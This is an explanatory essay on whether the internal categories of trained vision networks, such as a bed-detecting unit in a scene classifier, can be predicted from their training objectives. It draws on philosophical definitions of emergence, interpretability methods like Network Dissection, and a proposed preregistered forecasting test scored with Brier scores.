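# Whether the intermediate categories that arise in trained vision networks can be predicted from their training objectives

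## What it means for a category to arise inside a vision network

A vision network is a computer program that takes an image and computes an answer about it, such as the name of the scene in a photograph. Programmers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then uses example images to set millions of adjustable numbers inside it. The trained network often has internal parts that respond to kinds of image content nobody trained it to name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs whose only labels were 205 scene names, such as "bedroom" and "street". They found that unit 116 of a late layer responds to beds.

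The bed is an intermediate category here, meaning a class of image content that a network represents somewhere between its input and its output. It is also emergent, because it was not among the training labels or targets. Some definitions of emergence add that nobody could have foreseen the category, but the plain sense leaves that open. Once someone has found the bed unit, it is easy to explain, since bedrooms contain beds and streets do not. It is harder to say whether anyone could have derived the category from the training task beforehand, and the answer depends on exactly what must be derived and from what information.

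### From pixels to a scene name

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue. The network processes this grid in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (one of the adjustable numbers), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

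In a convolutional network, each unit has weights for a small window of the layer below and applies the same weights at every position of the window. Take a window three pixels high and three wide, with weights of +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. On an evenly lit wall, the weighted sum of the pixels is 0. Where a bright area (pixel value 1) meets a dark one (value 0) on its right, the sum is 3. The unit therefore produces a map of the image with high values along vertical edges that go from bright to dark. Units in later layers apply their weights to such maps instead of to pixels, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. Zhou and colleagues measured the patch of image that effectively drives a unit and found it was about 18 pixels wide in an early layer and about 72 in the late layer with the bed unit. That late layer has 256 units, each with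 a map of 6 by 6 numbers. Units in the layers after it each give a single number for the whole image, and the final layer has one unit for each of the 205 scene names.

The other main design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes these lists in proportions computed from their content. A given entry, taken across all the lists, serves as a unit because it too has a value for each place in the image.

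The network converts its final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then needs an objective, a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. For naming scenes this is usually the cross-entropy, which for one photograph labelled "bedroom" is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to "bedroom". At p = 0.5 the loss L is 0.693, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.105. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 205 names would have a loss of 5.32. The objective for the whole training set is the average of L over the photographs, and beds appear nowhere in it.

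Training starts from random weights. For each small batch of photographs, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient on the score of the correct name has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that name, so it is five times as large for a photograph with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.9. The loss influences an inner unit only through that unit's effect on the final scores. Alain and Bengio (2016) likewise argue in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that cross-entropy directly encourages the last layer to make the classes easy to separate, and that any such separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

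Self-supervised training uses targets made from the images themselves instead of human labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* uses the contrastive form, which trains the network to give each image an output similar to those for altered versions of the same image and different from those for every other image. Images from the same category still end up with similar outputs even though the objective does not presuppose object categories, so every category inside such a network is emergent.

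### One unit, a direction, or a readout

To say that a network "has" the category bed can mean quite different things.

On the strictest reading, a category arises in a network only if a single unit detects it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compare the places where a unit's response is in its top 0.5 per cent with outlines that people have drawn around beds, lamps and so on. Their score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a bed fills 100, and 50 of these overlap, the IoU is 50/150, or one third. They count a unit as a concept detector when its IoU over the whole image collection exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold.

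A category may also correspond to a direction in the space of unit activations. At one place in the image, the 256 units give 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A weighted sum of many units defines a direction in this space, and it can be high on beds even if no single unit is. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) give a reason to expect this in *Net2Vec*, which is that a complex scene may call for far more categories than a layer has units. They fitted weighted sums for 682 labelled concepts in AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs of objects. The weighted sum marked out where a concept lies in an image at least as well as the best single unit for 92 per cent of the concepts in the first layer and 76 per cent in the fifth. A single unit can also respond to several categories, as one in the fifth layer does to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

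A layer is in superposition when it represents more categories than it has units, using overlapping directions. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders as a promising way to separate overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

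An experiment by Bau and colleagues shows the difference between a unit and a direction. They randomly rotated the axes of the 256 units in a late layer of a scene network, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. This loses no information, since a later step can undo the rotation exactly. After the rotation, the number of distinct categories with their own detector unit fell by 80 per cent, even though the categories were still there as directions. Good performance on the task therefore does not require categories to have their own units, and predicting "a bed unit" is a stronger claim than predicting "a bed direction".

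On the weakest reading, a category has arisen in a layer if somebody can train a readout, a small extra model that takes the layer's numbers as input, to detect whether a bed is present. Alain and Bengio call their linear readouts probes, and training one amounts to searching for a direction. A non-linear readout can also recover patterns that lie along no single direction, but then the readout does some of the computation itself. This reading becomes empty if the readout can be arbitrarily powerful. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, so a strong enough readout could find the bed in the raw image, where no category has arisen. Even modest probes need a comparison with an untrained network, because Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut a probe's error on images of handwritten digits from 8 to 2 per cent.

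### What fixes a trained network

*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists three components that designers specify: the objective, the architecture (how units are arranged and connected) and the learning rule. *Beyond the reducing valve* adds the training data as a fourth. The learning rule is part of the training procedure, which also includes the random starting weights, the order of the images and the number of steps. Together, the objective, training data, architecture and training procedure determine the trained network.

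Let C(O, D, A, P) be the set of intermediate categories in a network trained with objective O, images D, architecture A and procedure P. Predicting the category "bed" from all four means claiming that it belongs to C(O, D, A, P) for one fully specified combination. Predicting it from the objective alone is a much stronger claim, that "bed" belongs to C(O, D, A, P) for the given O and nearly any reasonable choice of D, A and P. Evidence that "bed" arises under one combination does little to support this stronger claim.

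In one sense the claim about all four ingredients is trivial, because training is a computation, and anyone who has the four exactly can run it and inspect the result. But exact reproduction is difficult in practice. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, fixed both the starting weights and the order of the images, and repeated runs still differed because the graphics processors' arithmetic varied slightly. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.02, compared with 0.027 when they also varied the starting weights and image order. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single starting weight by the smallest step the number format allows led to a substantially different network.

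Different scores do not prove that a category for beds appeared or disappeared. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports a closer case, in which networks judged whether shapes were the same or different. All runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples. For the two models that generalised best, most runs did well on new kinds of images, but one or two runs in five did markedly worse. The order of the examples apparently determined whether the network found the general solution.

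Taken literally, the claim that the objective alone predicts a network's categories is false, because the formula −ln p is the same for scenes, dogs and handwritten digits. Adding the list of labels helps, but training on the label "bedroom" favours a bed detector only if the bedroom pictures show beds. Cropping the beds out would remove the reason for the detector without changing the objective. The images also matter when there are no labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* notes that a contrastive network trained only on faces develops features for telling faces apart, although the same objective gives broader features on a broader set of images. Architecture also affects the detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent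 but the number of concept detectors dropped considerably. The claim usually worth testing is therefore that the objective and the images together predict the categories, even when the architecture and random start vary.

### Five things a prediction could be about

The obvious thing to predict is *which* categories appear. This prediction is a list, which can be wrong by including categories that never arise or by omitting some that do. A list of only objects would have been incomplete for the scene network, where Zhou and colleagues found that 115 of the 256 units in the late layer did not detect objects. There may also be a limit to how complete any list can be. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks that differed only in their random start, and found that some features recurred across networks while others appeared in only one.

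Predicting how many categories will appear is different from predicting which ones, and a prediction could have the right number but the wrong list. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in networks from different random starts. Widening the late layer from 256 to 768 units produced more distinct detectors, but 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further gain. They suggest that the architecture may have reached its capacity, or that only a limited number of categories may be useful for naming scenes. One could hope to derive the number from the objective and the images only if the second explanation is correct.

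The *layer* in which a category arises can already be roughly predicted. Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more objects and parts in the fifth. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar order in a transformer, with colours and simple textures early, objects in the middle and scenes late. Attention can combine distant patches from the first layer on, so the growing windows of a convolutional network cannot be the whole reason for this order. If they were, the training objective would explain little of it.

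*The unit* that detects beds is the one target that the objective, images and architecture cannot determine even in principle. Swapping unit 116 with unit 7, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. Li and colleagues point out that any trained network has many equivalents of this kind, so only the training procedure, including its random start, can determine that unit 116 is the one that detects beds. It is more reasonable to predict that beds will have a unit of their own somewhere, but even this looks doubtful in the deeper layers. In one of their networks, 17 per cent of first-layer units had no counterpart in another network with a correlation of at least 0.5. The figure was 92 per cent in the fourth layer and 75 per cent in the fifth.

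The last thing to predict is when in training a category appears. In the scene network of Bau and colleagues, object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, which is roughly one pass through the photographs and a thirtieth of the standard run. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) tracked the features of a network that learns to match images with text, from 1 per cent of training to the end, and found that concepts emerge early but some features later switch to a different concept. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) notes that researchers typically notice concept structure only after the fact, and proposes a signal, computed without labels, for when that structure first becomes available. Because the signal requires a training run already under way, it could date a category's arrival but could not predict it before the run.

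## What counts as unpredictable, and how to test it

Whether anyone could have predicted the bed unit depends on who is predicting and what they are allowed to know. Philosophers have had the same problem with properties such as the transparency of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002) describes definitions under which a property of a complex system is emergent if nobody could have predicted it, even with a thorough knowledge of the parts and their laws. These definitions differ over whether "nobody" means no one in practice, no finite knower, or no knower at all, even an ideal one.

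Nobody can work through 2.4 million photographs by hand, but a person with a computer can find out which categories arise by training the network and inspecting it. An ideal knower could do the same in an instant. C. D. Broad, a British philosopher, argued in 1925 that even an ideal knower, whom he called the mathematical archangel, could not predict some properties. He thought chemists had to study samples of silver chloride to learn its properties, however much they knew about silver and chlorine. Nothing in a scene network is unpredictable in Broad's sense, because each new set of weights follows from the last by arithmetic.

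### Relative to a theory

In 1948, the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim rejected Broad's view. Their counterexample was Mendeleev, who in 1871 used regularities among the known chemical elements to predict germanium and several of its properties correctly, before chemists discovered it in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that whether a property is called emergent depends on what people know at the time, so it may stop being emergent as they learn more.

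Hempel and Oppenheim define a characteristic W of an object as emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if W cannot be deduced, using T, from a description of the object's parts in terms of G. Whether W is emergent has no answer until all three are specified. The volume of a brick wall can be found by adding the volumes of its parts if the parts are bricks, but not if they are molecules. The choice of G matters because nothing is emergent if G can include properties such as hydrogen's property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen.

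The need for a theory is clearest in their example of sarco-lactic acid, which rotates the plane of polarised light. To predict this, a chemist needs to know that the molecule contains a carbon atom bonded to four different atoms or groups, and needs a law connecting such carbon atoms with the rotation of light. The rotation is emergent for a chemist who doesn't have the law.

Suppose the object is the trained scene network and W is the presence of a unit that detects beds. If the parts are the units and G includes their weights, arithmetic is enough to find the bed unit. W is then not emergent, but only because the description already contains the result of training. A more useful version restricts the information to what exists before training. Hempel and Oppenheim mention such a version, which they credit to Henle. It leaves out parts and counts a phenomenon as emergent if accepted theories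 cannot predict it from the data available before it occurs.

For the bed unit, those data are the objective, the images, the architecture and the training procedure. The theory is whatever people know in general about how such networks learn. Suppose researchers had established a law that a scene network acquires a detector for any object found in over half the photographs of one scene and under 1 per cent of the photographs of other scenes. Someone who knew this law could count the beds in the images and deduce, without training the network, that it would acquire a bed detector. Someone who knew only the rules of gradient descent could not, so the category would be emergent for that person but not for the first, although the network is the same.

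Strict deduction is a demanding standard, because a law with exceptions can only make an outcome probable. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that most or all of the laws of sociology might turn out to be statistical. It seems reasonable to accept statistical laws for networks too, since they differ from one random initialization to the next.

### Derivable only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a definition that does not depend on what people currently know. It applies to a system with many small parts and a rule, called the microdynamic, for how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result.

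Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns called gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau adds that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Other cases need no simulation. For example, an entirely dead grid obviously never produces a glider.

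In a scene network, the parts are the weights and the microdynamic is a single training step. The external conditions are the starting weights and the training images in the order they are shown. Bedau also counts chance events as external conditions, which would include the tiny arithmetic differences between runs on graphics processors. Training is then the simulation, and it derives the bed detector, but it is still an open question whether a shorter method could derive it too.

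For some training sets, a shorter argument is easy to find. We can tell without training a network that it cannot learn about beds from blank grey images alone. Real photographs offer no such easy argument, but that does not prove that no shortcut exists. For the Game of Life, there is a proof that no general shortcut exists. A Life grid can run any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle. This proof still allows shortcuts for particular patterns, and it has little bearing on what a network learns from ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

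It is also hard to say what counts as simulation. Suppose someone trains a network a tenth of the size on a tenth of the photographs and correctly infers which categories the full network will form. They have not run the full network's training, but they have still relied on a kind of simulation.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a different objection, raised by Wilson in 2013, that a criterion based on what is not derivable can only be about knowledge, not about the world. One answer, from Bedau's original paper, is that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them. That may meet the philosophical objection, but it makes the claim hard to test, because although a working shortcut would refute it, no number of failed attempts to find one could establish it.

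Weakly emergent patterns can still be forecast well. Most random Game of Life grids soon produce a glider, and anyone can measure how often by running many grids. Bedau expresses this as a law that a random grid produces a glider with probability k. Researchers could find a similar law for bed detectors by training many networks, even if they could not derive any detector from the objective.

### Surprise and the designer's goals

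Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives "weak emergence" a second meaning, calling a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the low-level domain. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced from the low-level domain even in principle, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A later wording of his, quoted by Closer To Truth, adds that the phenomenon must arise from the low-level domain. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because they are unexpected given the rules of Life, although they follow from the rules and the starting pattern.

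Whether a bed detector is unexpected depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows only about weighted sums, gradient descent and the formula −ln p has no reason to expect beds rather than boats, but someone who has looked through the photographs might well guess beds. Chalmers offers his definitions as first approximations and admits that the relation between them depends on how one understands "unexpected". An experiment would therefore have to specify an observer and what that observer may see. It would also have to record the observer's expectations before they learn the result, since almost anyone can feel that they expected beds after hearing about unit 116.

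Twelve years earlier, Chalmers (1990), in *Thoughts on emergence*, had described emergence as a psychological property that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and partly on how hard the observer finds it to deduce the property. After trying several definitions, he arrived at one based on design, in which a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not one of the designer's goals. One of his examples is an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although nobody built the number 35 into it. He also includes neural networks, which he calls connectionist networks, because people design them only at a low level.

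On this definition, the bed detector is emergent if the programmer wanted only scene names, but not if the programmer chose scene names in the hope of getting object detectors, even if the resulting networks are identical. Chalmers notices the problem himself when he remarks that designers of such networks hope for complex high-level properties. The definition also has nothing to do with prediction, since a programmer who wanted only scene names might still know that bed detectors would appear.

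### Decoding the layers

In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys applies these ideas directly to convolutional networks and separates three kinds of emergence. In ontological emergence, one thing in the world arises from another. In inferential emergence, consequences arise from existing representations through reasoning. In conceptual emergence, people need a new way of representing a phenomenon to understand it or describe it effectively.

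According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own account of ontological emergence relies on what he calls fusion, in which the properties of the components merge and stop existing separately, and the result has new causal powers. The bed unit does not fit this account, because its weights remain separate numbers that a programmer can change one at a time. It is a better candidate for conceptual emergence, because a person needs the concept of a bed to understand what the unit does, even though nothing in the list of weights looks like a bed.

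Humphreys grants that convolutional networks look at first like a good case of emergence. Their layers resemble the levels philosophers describe, and each layer has new representations that depend on the previous layer but seem autonomous. For a long time, though, nobody could interpret those representations. He compares them to a sinogram, the raw record from a medical scanner, which most people cannot interpret until a mathematical transformation turns it into a picture of the body.

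For networks, Humphreys cites a method by Zeiler and Fergus that maps the activity of a layer back to pixels. It shows that the first layer represents edges and the next represents combinations of edges. Later layers keep combining features from earlier ones until the network classifies the image. He thinks that this compositional structure "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring".

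That makes the bed unit less mysterious, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it. The decoding works only on a network that is already trained. Knowing that each layer combines patterns from the layer below still leaves many possibilities. There are about 8.8 billion ways to choose just five of 256 lower patterns, before considering weights or positions. Composition explains how a network can detect beds, but not why training produced that combination instead of another.

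Humphreys also leaves open whether the readable pictures are artefacts of the transformation that produces them. In the discussion under his essay, he mentions that hiding part of an object can make a network fail suddenly where a person would cope, which he takes as a hint that parts of images may combine less reliably than words do. He finds it unsurprising that networks match human concepts when people have labelled the training images and want usable answers. He would be more interested in a network trained without labels whose inner representations had a stable interpretation but matched no existing word. A forecaster could not list such a category by name, so any test that starts from a list of names would miss it.

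### Emergence without a failed prediction

Some recent accounts drop unpredictability as a requirement. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty. In this account, a property of a system is emergent if the system's individual parts lack it. Shininess is an emergent property of a piece of gold, for example, because a single gold atom is not shiny. McKenzie lists unpredictability among many features associated with emergence, but notes that nobody has established whether it is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

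On this account the bed detector is emergent because no single weight detects beds, and it would still be emergent if someone had predicted it exactly. But almost everything qualifies as emergent under this definition. Chalmers had already dismissed a similar one in a 1990 note because filing cabinets and decks of cards satisfy it. A unit with random weights also responds to some pattern that none of its weights could detect alone, so novelty does not distinguish a bed detector from a random unit.

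*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It requires a new and shorter description that still predicts what the system does, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require surprise or sudden change. One sign of it is novel bases, which are new internal elements that serve as an alphabet for encoding regularities. Categories such as beds, lamps and windows could be such elements.

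The late layer of the scene network produces 9,216 numbers for each photograph. One test is whether a few dozen category values are enough to predict the network's answers. If so, the categories would have replaced the more detailed description. A unit that responds to beds would not count if it had no effect on the answers, because Krakauer and colleagues want the internal representation to accompany success at the task.

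Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, complex behaviour comes from simple parts. A quartz crystal, for example, produces electricity under pressure because of simple interactions between its atoms, and nobody designed it to do so. Brains and trained networks are knowledge-in systems, which take their structure from a complex environment. Emergence is harder to claim for these systems. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into a network, but they accept some learned or evolved cases, including the filters of visual neurons that compare the centre of a small region with its surroundings.

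An experiment on forecasting therefore has to separate what the forecaster knows about the photographs from what the forecaster knows about the objective.

In machine learning, "emergence" often has another meaning. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues, which covers abilities that large language models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) got 8 per cent of three-digit additions right, and a model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps become steady improvement under a more continuous measure of success, although other researchers doubt how general this is. The dispute is about test scores across model sizes, not categories inside one network, but the choice of measure can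 also make concept detectors seem to appear suddenly. If a unit counts as a detector once its IoU passes 0.04, a rise from 0.039 to 0.041 makes it a new detector even though it has hardly changed.

### The definitions side by side

The table applies each definition to a bed detector in a scene network.

| Definition | Who must fail to predict | From what information | By what means | How long the failure lasts | Is the bed detector emergent? |
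|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | Anyone who relies on theory T | Chosen attributes of chosen parts | Deduction from T | Until a better theory arrives | Yes, until a law connects the task and images with the categories |
| Bedau | Anyone, however fast at calculating | The microdynamic and external conditions | Any derivation except simulation | For ever | Only if no shortcut exists |
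| Chalmers, weak | A particular observer | The low-level principles | The observer's expectations | Until the observer learns more | Depends on what the observer knows |
| Chalmers, strong | Even an ideal reasoner | All low-level truths | Deduction | For ever | No |
| Chalmers, by design | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, unless the designer wanted it |
| Humphreys, conceptual | Nobody, but existing concepts must be inadequate | Existing representations | Understanding, not prediction | Until people adopt a new representation | At first sight, though decoding weakens the case |
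| McKenzie | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | If a short description in terms of categories predicts the network's answers |
| Wei and colleagues | Someone who studies smaller models | Scores of smaller models | Extrapolation | Until someone extrapolates better | The definition covers abilities, not categories |

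If a laboratory trains twenty scene networks from different random starts and finds a bed detector in every one, its researchers will confidently expect another in the twenty-first. For them, the detector is therefore not emergent in Chalmers's weak sense. It is still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if training is the only way to derive it. If the researchers had wanted bed detectors all along, it is not emergent under a definition based on what the designers wanted. McKenzie would call it emergent whatever the researchers expected or wanted.

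An experiment on prediction can therefore settle only some of these claims. Successful forecasts made without any training runs would count against Bedau's kind of emergence and suggest that the forecaster has the kind of theory Hempel and Oppenheim had in mind, but they would not affect McKenzie's verdict.

### Explanations that would fit either result

A good explanation of the bed unit is not evidence that someone could have predicted it, because its absence would have been just as easy to explain. The usual explanation is that a bed detector helps the network to name bedrooms. If the researchers had found no bed unit, they could have said that lamps, curtains and pillows were enough to identify a bedroom.

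Hempel and Oppenheim describe the same weakness in explanations of human behaviour, using the sociologist Edgar Zilsel's example of a town under heavy bombing. It would seem natural for the townspeople's morale to collapse, but also for them to become defiant. Hempel and Oppenheim accept explanations given after the event, provided that the assumptions are testable and general laws connect them with the outcome.

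Explaining a feature by its usefulness also doesn't show that it could have been predicted. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that we can't infer that blood contains red cells from the fact that they help the body absorb oxygen, since something else might have done so instead. Likewise, a bed detector may lower the loss, but other features might lower it as much, and gradient descent might find those first. Predicting the detector would require a law about which of several useful features training produces.

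An advance prediction avoids the problem because the forecaster has to choose an outcome while both are still possible, as Mendeleev did with germanium.

### A test for advance predictions

A fair test of whether the objective predicts the categories could follow five steps.

1. State what information the forecaster may use. It might be only the objective and the list of labels, or it might include the photographs, the architecture or some small pilot runs. Pilot runs turn the exercise into a test of whether results carry over from one network to another. Published findings are a problem as well, because a forecaster who has read about unit 116 is remembering the bed detector, not deriving it. New images or an unusual objective would reduce this risk.

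2. Fix a list of candidate categories, including plausible ones that may not appear. For a scene network, the list might contain sinks and ceilings as well as beds. The forecaster gives each candidate a probability.

3. Record the forecast before anyone inspects the network. The forecaster can deposit a dated copy in a public archive, together with the code that will look for the categories. Training may already be complete, provided that nobody has examined the result.

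4. Choose the detection threshold in advance, and say whether a category needs its own unit or only a direction. Someone who can adjust the threshold afterwards can make a doubtful category appear or disappear. The plan should also include checks that the detectors are not artefacts of the measurement.

5. Choose a baseline, meaning a simple forecast that makes no use of the objective, and a rule for scoring both forecasts.

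The choice of candidates affects the result. Suppose a list contains 105 plausible object parts and 105 absurd ones, such as submarine periscopes in a collection of bedroom photographs. A forecaster can do well just by ruling out the absurd half. The candidates should therefore all be things that appear in the images.

Some features depend on the network's random starting weights, so it is better to forecast how often each category will appear across several trained networks. If a category for beds appears in half of them, a forecast of 50 per cent was right, even though nobody could have said which networks would have it.

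### What a forecast has to beat

The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. For N candidates it is

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to candidate i, and oᵢ is 1 if the category appeared and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent for everything scores 0.25.

Suppose that 34 of the 105 plausible parts turn out to have a detector. A forecaster who cannot tell the parts apart, but gives each of them 32 per cent, would score

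B = (34 × 0.68² + 71 × 0.32²) / 105 ≈ 0.22.

A prediction from the objective has to score lower than this to show any knowledge of which parts appear. The percentage of correct answers would be a poor substitute for the Brier score, because someone who predicted that no part would ever appear would be right about 71 of the 105 (68 per cent) while missing every detector. Their Brier score would be 0.32.

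Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to 40 of the parts and a 10 per cent chance to the other 65. If 28 of the 40 and 6 of the 65 appear, the score is 0.13, about 40 per cent below the baseline. If the forecaster had instead called the 40 certain and the 65 impossible, there would have been 18 errors and a worse score of 0.17.

The baseline of 32 per cent has an unfair advantage because it uses the total of 34, which nobody knew beforehand. A more realistic baseline would take its rate from earlier networks. If that rate were 20 per cent, the baseline would score 0.23 and be slightly easier to beat. A forecaster can also rank the parts well but expect too many of them overall, so it is worth reporting separately how often the forecaster gave higher probabilities to parts that appeared than to parts that did not. The 105 parts are also not independent trials. If the network detects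 the wheels of cars, it probably detects the wheels of buses too, so a single lucky guess may count twice.

A forecaster might score well below 0.22 from the photographs alone, by favouring parts that are large and common, so a low score would not show that knowing the objective helped. The baseline should include a forecast from someone who has the same images but does not know the objective. If that person scores 0.16 and a forecaster who also knows the objective scores 0.13, knowing the objective improved the score by 0.03. An untrained network is also a useful comparison, as it is for probes.

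Researchers can test the role of the objective more directly by training two networks on the same photographs with different objectives. The forecaster then predicts which categories will appear in only one network. Knowing which parts are large or common does not help by itself, because both networks see the same images.

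## Observation: labelling single units in image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues compared the scene network that contains the bed unit with a second network of the same architecture, AlexNet, trained to name 1,000 kinds of object and animal from 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. Both the labels and the photographs differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half showing scenes and half single objects, and picked out the 100 that activated each layer most strongly. The networks differed less in an early layer, where 55 of the object network's 100 images and 47 of the scene network's were object pictures, than in the last layer before the output, where the numbers were 78 and 24.

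### Naming a unit from its strongest images

To find out which parts of a photograph the scene network relies on, Zhou and colleagues divided photographs into segments. They repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network misclassified the photograph. When the segments were objects that people had outlined, the bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, a wall in 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. Bookcases remained in 96 per cent of bookstores. The classification "bedroom" therefore depends heavily on the part of the picture that contains the bed. This doesn't show that anything inside the network detects beds, because the network could be using the folds of a duvet or the pattern of a bedspread.

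To label the units, the researchers took the 60 images to which each unit responded most strongly and cut out the regions that produced the response. They showed these regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described in their own words what the regions had in common, marked any that did not fit, and sorted their description into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes.

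A unit's precision is the share of the 60 regions that fit the name. Zhou and colleagues counted only units with a precision above 75 per cent, about 60 per cent of the units in each layer. A lamp unit passed with 84 per cent, while a unit that workers named "pool table" failed with 70. Many objects had more than one unit. In the late layer, 15 units detected buildings, and six each detected a particular type of lamp. In the same layer of the object network, 15 units detected dogs, which is less surprising because so many of ImageNet's labels are animals.

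### Who should have been surprised

Zhou and colleagues call it surprising that reliable object detectors appeared without any object labels, and that the scene network had more of them than the network trained on objects. They also say in the same introduction that the objects in a scene largely define what kind of scene it is, which is a good reason to expect this. They think a convolutional network is flexible enough to have learned other codes instead, such as textures, the overall layout of the image, or a tally of small patches regardless of position.

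The result is surprising in Chalmers's weak sense, but only to someone who thinks a network needs object labels to form object detectors. It has no bearing on Bedau's definition, because nobody had shown that training was the only way to derive the detectors. It also does not supply the law that Hempel and Oppenheim would ask for. The fact that scenes consist of objects cannot serve as that law, because it would be just as true if the network had learned to recognise scenes by texture.

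A further analysis by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to such a law. They asked why some objects had units that detected them and others did not, using 8,220 photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene in which people had outlined every object. How often an object appeared had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of units that detected it. How useful the object was for telling scenes apart had a correlation of 0.84, measured by counting the scenes that the object, taken alone, identified better than any other object did.

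Anyone with the outlined photographs could work out those counts before training a network, so the rule can be used to make forecasts. But Zhou and colleagues tried it only on units they had already labelled in a single network, after comparing it with one alternative. A few objects with many units, such as buildings, could account for much of the correlation. The rule also does not cover the 115 units that detect no object. It still needs to be tested on a new set of scenes, with predictions made before training.

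### Network Dissection

Paying people to look at 60 images per unit is slow and misses how the unit responds to other images. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with a fixed collection of labelled images called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, each with at least ten images. People labelled most of these concepts pixel by pixel.

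The method starts by running every image through the network and collecting the responses of one unit, k, at every position. It then finds the threshold T for the unit's top 0.5 per cent. Because the unit's map is much coarser than the photograph, the next step enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation. Let M be the set of pixels where the enlarged map reaches T, and let L be the set of pixels that people labelled with a concept c, such as "bed". The score is

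IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where |·| counts pixels and both sums run over all images that carry labels of the same kind as c. The unit receives the concept with the highest score, and counts as a detector if that score passes the 0.04 cut-off. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

Suppose the collection has ten images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 100,000 pixels in all. The unit marks the top 0.5 per cent, which is 500 pixels. Beds fill 5,000 pixels, and 300 of the marked pixels lie on beds. The union is 500 + 5,000 − 300 = 5,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/5,200, or 0.058, and the unit passes as a bed detector. Yet it has marked only 6 per cent of the bed pixels, and 40 per cent of the pixels it marked are not on beds.

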